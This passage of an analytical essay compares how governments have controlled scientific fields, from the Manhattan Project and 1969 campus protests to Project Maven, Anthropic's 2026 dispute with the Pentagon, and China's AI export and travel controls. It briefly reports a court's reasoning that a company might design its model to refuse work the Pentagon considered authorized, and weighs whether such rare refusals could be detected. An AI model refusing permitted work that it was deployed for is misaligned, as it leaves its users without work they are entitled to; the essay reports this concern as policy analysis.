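The word "licensing" is somewhat misleading, though. Under a normal licensing system, companies know what they must prove and how long a decision will take, and they can appeal. The labs had none of these protections in June. The letter to Anthropic would fall well short of the Supreme Court's conditions for licensing speech. The arrangement was also milder than a strict licensing system. Approval for GPT-5.6 took 12 days, and officials did not permanently refuse either company. Two cases within a few weeks are not enough to show how the government would treat a lab that openly declined to share its next model.

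### What would need an act of Congress

Officials can already classify the government's own information, write secrecy into contracts, control exports of model weights and ask labs to delay a release. They would need a new act of Congress to require a licence before any powerful model is released, even to Americans, or to make private AI research secret from the moment someone does it. They would also need a new act to require clearances for private researchers in general, including those without a government contract.

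An older statute is unlikely to be enough to support a compulsory licensing system. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Just Security expects courts to quickly block any compulsory permit system that lacks plausible backing in a statute. Judges often give presidents more freedom on national security, so the result isn't certain, but the power to license a whole industry would be a large one to read into a law about exports or military supplies.

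Some members of Congress have proposed a clearer legal basis for restricting models. Conner mentions two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and asks for a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

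An agency created by such a law might still be too slow. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a major draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. After those seven or eight months, the models that prompted the rule may be out of date. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from many of these steps. This would let it act faster but would also remove some of the protection against arbitrary decisions that Anthropic lacked in June.

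## How danger and the consent of researchers shaped the outcome

A government with the legal power to restrict a field still needs a reason to use that power, and it needs skilled people to continue the work. These needs suggest two explanations for why the four fields fared differently. The first is that a state takes over a field when its leaders feel they face an emergency. If so, one bad scare could bring frontier AI labs under government control whatever their staff think. The second is that a state can take over only as much as researchers agree to give up, in which case a few hundred key people could prevent a takeover of the labs by refusing to cooperate.

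The two are hard to separate in wartime, because the danger that alarms a government also persuades researchers to help it.

### Why physicists joined the bomb project and stayed

Many of the physicists who prompted the British and American bomb projects had fled Nazi Germany or its allies, and they feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In March 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily. The figure was far too low, but it persuaded British officials to take the bomb seriously. Frisch and Peierls wrote that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a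 similar one. Frisch had time to work on the problem partly because, as an enemy alien, he could not join the university's secret radar research.

This fear lost its basis well before the bomb was ready. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. Most of the scientists did not hear about the papers, but all of them knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945. Even then, almost nobody left, and work at Los Alamos sped up.

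Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left, described in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) why his colleagues stayed after the danger that had led them to join was gone. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as they had predicted. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried that leaving would hurt their careers. Robert Wilson, who led a division at Los Alamos, called a meeting to discuss what the bomb would do to the world. By his account, Oppenheimer persuaded the group that they should finish the bomb because the coming United Nations ought to know such a weapon existed.

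### Rotblat and the Franck Report

Rotblat had begun working on the bomb in Liverpool because he thought only a British bomb could deter Hitler. His wife was trapped in Warsaw and died in the Holocaust. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944. Forty years later, he recalled General Groves saying at a dinner that March that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to go home. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He showed that much of it was false, and they let him leave on Christmas Eve on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. The story of the dinner depends on his memory, but the date and manner of his departure are well established.

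He is usually considered the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. A few others had declined to join. Lise Meitner, who with Frisch had first explained fission, turned down a place on the British team. Isidor Rabi refused to become Oppenheimer's deputy and kept working on radar, though he visited Los Alamos as an adviser. Historians have found no evidence that any of these decisions delayed the bomb.

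The Franck Report was a protest by scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, with Szilard among its members. In June 1945 they urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and lose the United States the trust it needed for an agreement on international control. Five days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

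In July the laboratory's director polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 percent preferred a test in the United States with Japanese observers. The option of a demonstration in Japan was vague enough that a supporter of bombing Hiroshima could have chosen it, so the poll does not show that most of the scientists opposed the way the bomb was used. It does show that the Army could use the bomb without the agreement of the scientists it had needed to build it.

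### What scientists' agreement could change

Researchers had more power over the terms of their work than over its purpose. Groves originally planned to commission the Los Alamos scientists as Army officers. In early 1943 Rabi and Robert Bacher, a colleague from the radar laboratory, told Oppenheimer that good physicists would not come on those terms. When Bacher accepted a job, he wrote that his letter would also serve as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. Groves agreed to keep the staff civilian at first, and he never made them officers. They could bargain because he needed these particular people quickly and they had good jobs elsewhere.

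The hydrogen bomb decision is the clearest test of whether danger outweighed researchers' refusal. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash program to build the bomb. All eight who attended the meeting, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Rabi, advised against it. Most of them warned that the bomb could become a weapon of genocide. President Truman ordered the work to proceed anyway in January 1950.

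The advisers' resistance did not last long. Fermi was helping with the calculations at Los Alamos by that summer, after the Korean War had begun. Hans Bethe had turned down Edward Teller's invitation to join the work, but he changed his mind after the war started, later saying he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical, and much of the experts' remaining opposition faded. A government that feels threatened may not need researchers' agreement at the start, because the threat and an interesting problem can persuade them later.

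Dictatorships depended even less on researchers' consent. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in 1945 asking to leave the bomb project, mainly because he could not stand Beria's management. The project continued without him, while he lost his institute the next year and worked for years in a laboratory at his country house.

### The campus protests of 1969

In the late 1960s many American researchers publicly withdrew their consent. Graduate students and senior professors at MIT asked their colleagues to stop research on March 4, 1969, and spend the day discussing the misuse of science. Other universities held similar events. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which still campaigns on nuclear weapons, grew out of the MIT faculty group behind the event. Most laboratories saw only a single day of lectures, but the protests against military research gained some well-known supporters.

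The protesters at MIT mainly targeted the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. Together with Lincoln Laboratory, it accounted for more than half of MIT's budget. A university panel recommended shifting the two laboratories toward civilian work, but few civilian sponsors could pay for engineering on that scale. In November 1969 police broke up a blockade of the Instrumentation Laboratory. The next year MIT decided to give up the laboratory, and in 1973 it became independent as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, named after its founder. It stayed in Cambridge, kept its Navy contracts and later designed the guidance for the Trident missiles that American submarines now carry.

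In April 1969, Stanford students spent nine days occupying an electronics laboratory that did secret military research. They also objected to the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization founded by the university's trustees in 1946, which worked on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency. Many protesters wanted Stanford to control the institute more closely so that the university could stop this work. The trustees agreed to end secret research on campus, but in 1970 they separated the institute from the university, which then had no say in the institute's work. The institute, later renamed SRI International, continued to work for the Pentagon, and one of its military-funded projects led to Apple's assistant Siri.

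Other universities did the same. Columbia had already separated from its Electronics Research Laboratory in 1967, and Cornell and Michigan gave up military laboratories in 1972. The protests made the universities more open, because secret work moved off campus, but they did little to reduce that work. Most of the engineers who designed missile guidance had never objected to it, and the people who did object could not have replaced or stopped them.

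### Where the cases separate the explanations

The table sets the two explanations beside the main episodes.

| Episode | Did the government feel an emergency? | Did researchers agree? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Barely | Yes | Scientists censored themselves |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Yes | Almost all | The Army controlled nearly everything |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Partly, after the spy scare | Many opposed strict secrecy | Permanent secrecy under civilian control |
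| Cryptography, 1977–81 | The NSA did, but Congress did not | Mostly no | Voluntary review |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Yes | Its senior advisers said no | A crash program |
| Campus laboratories, 1969–73 | Disputed | Specialists yes, campuses no | The same work, off campus |

The atomic bomb doesn't show whether the state's sense of danger or the researchers' consent explains the outcome, because both were present. Cryptography doesn't settle this either, because researchers resisted and the agency that saw a danger never persuaded Congress of it, so either fact could explain why compulsory review failed. The fission papers show that scientists can impose secrecy before a government wants it, which is evidence that the state's sense of danger isn't a necessary condition. The hydrogen bomb is evidence that researchers' consent isn't necessary either.

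Danger seems to better explain whether a government acts, while researchers' consent has more influence on how it acts. Physicists kept Los Alamos civilian and helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, but they did not prevent state control in either case. This conclusion rests heavily on weapons that needed a few thousand specialists from a much larger profession, so governments could usually find enough willing people.

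### Google and Project Maven

The first large refusal of military work in modern AI came from Google employees. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google's role became widely known in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

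The protest worked on Google because the company competed for scarce AI researchers and the contract was worth only millions of dollars. The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, became a leading contractor, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven software contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

Google removed its ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after its employees had won it. The company now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, commitments that leave room for most military work. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. In June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified systems, according to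 Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon needed replacements because Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest account of the dispute and relied mostly on facts neither side contested.

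Anthropic refused only some kinds of military work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor stop a forbidden use.

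In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were understandable but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave them three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, which would treat it as essential to national security.

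Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defense. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws.

The two laws led to two lawsuits, which had opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing them, had given it no hearing first, and had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin also noted that a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a new contract the day after the formal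 designation. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

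Katsas's reasoning is stronger than the government's first explanation because it concerns future models rather than secret access to old ones. The California record weakens his reasoning somewhat. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it and would probably notice if it refused ordinary military tasks. But a rare refusal in an unusual situation would be harder to find in advance.

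The dispute is still in court. The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In October, a separate case was still before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

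### Whether a company's refusal counts for more

A company can withhold far more than a single scientist can. Rotblat was one of hundreds of physicists at Los Alamos when he left, but the military stood to lose a model that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities" when the Pentagon and Anthropic broke off relations.

But refusing to supply a government works only if its other suppliers refuse too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Szilard's campaign for silence had similarly failed in 1939 because one team in Paris kept publishing. Anthropic also had less control over its finished work than a physicist who resigns. The physicist takes his skill with him, but the Pentagon could keep running the copies of Claude it already had, and Trump allowed up to six months to phase them out.

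A rich company can survive punishment better than an individual can. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Yet its revenue grew several times over between February and October, so its civilian customers more than made up for the loss. A smaller lab that depended on a few large contractors might have given in. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for rehearing, argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

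The opposing argument is that an elected government should decide how to fight, within the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude for unrelated civilian work, the most far-reaching part of Hegseth's order.

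The administration has since written its position into policy. Its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security includes a clause against suppliers disabling deployed systems, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that the memorandum doesn't settle who decides which uses are acceptable. Agencies may also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's aims, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Future suppliers therefore know before they sign that they could lose the contract over limits like Anthropic's.

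Engineers may have more power than their employers in one respect. A court can order a company to deliver a product, but making a model do something new takes willing and capable staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, although their companies were competing for Anthropic's military business. They signed it in a personal capacity and did not threaten to stop work. The 2018 protest shows that such a threat can change a company's policy, but it has not yet changed a government's.

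### The Super Intelligence Force

Officials regard AI as a security matter, but the government's main new body looks more like a policy review than an emergency command. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to the president and his chief of staff and will consult companies, consumers and religious organizations.

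Its members come from both the security and the economic sides of the government. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, leads the group with Clayton. Other members include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified blacklisting Anthropic. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The deadline is February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement.

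By comparison, Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940 after a meeting of about ten minutes, and the committee was signing contracts within months. The week before Trump announced the new force, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A president who expected a catastrophe soon would probably have asked for more. Still, choosing an intelligence chief gives the security agencies an early say in the recommendations.

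Officials moved faster once they saw a specific danger. When the labs reported progress toward breaking encryption, the government asked them to pause that research, and by most accounts they did. The pause fits both explanations, danger and consent, since the labs may have agreed because they saw the same danger.

### China's controls on technology and staff

China has tightened control over its AI industry without declaring an emergency or visibly seeking researchers' consent. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would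 simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

The reported limits on people are less formal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. China has published no general rule of this kind, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the limits affect or how strictly officials apply them.

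These measures control who may leave the country but let companies publish a great deal. DeepSeek, for example, kept publishing after the reports about passports. The American physicists of 1940, by contrast, gave up publication but remained free to move. China's approach suggests that a state can control a field's researchers without their consent, though a government sure of their loyalty would have less reason to keep their passports.

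### Foreign-born researchers, then and now

The wartime projects depended on foreigners whom the security services distrusted. In 1940 Army investigators advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, describing Fermi as a Fascist and Szilard as pro-German, although both had left Europe to escape those regimes. Fermi remained an enemy alien until October 1942, less than two months before he started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. That autumn Groves tried to have Szilard interned, but the Secretary of War refused. At Los Alamos, Bethe ran the theoretical division, and George Kistiakowsky, who came from Kyiv, ran the explosives division.

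Foreigners are at least as important to American AI. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied authors at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The share of foreigners at frontier labs may differ, because the study also included universities and ordinary companies, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality.

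Chinese researchers in the United States are in a different political position from the refugees. Fermi and Bethe had strong reasons to want the enemy government to lose, and it had little left to offer them. Most of the Chinese researchers are there for work or study, and many have family in China whom officials there could pressure. American security officers therefore have more reason to worry about them than the Army had to worry about Fermi. The officers also have less leverage over them, because a researcher who loses access to an American lab can find well-paid work in several other countries.

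The United States has already lost one important scientist this way. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American air force during the war. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a communist and took away his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, until his knowledge was out of date, and then let him go to China. There he led the program that built the country's first ballistic missiles.
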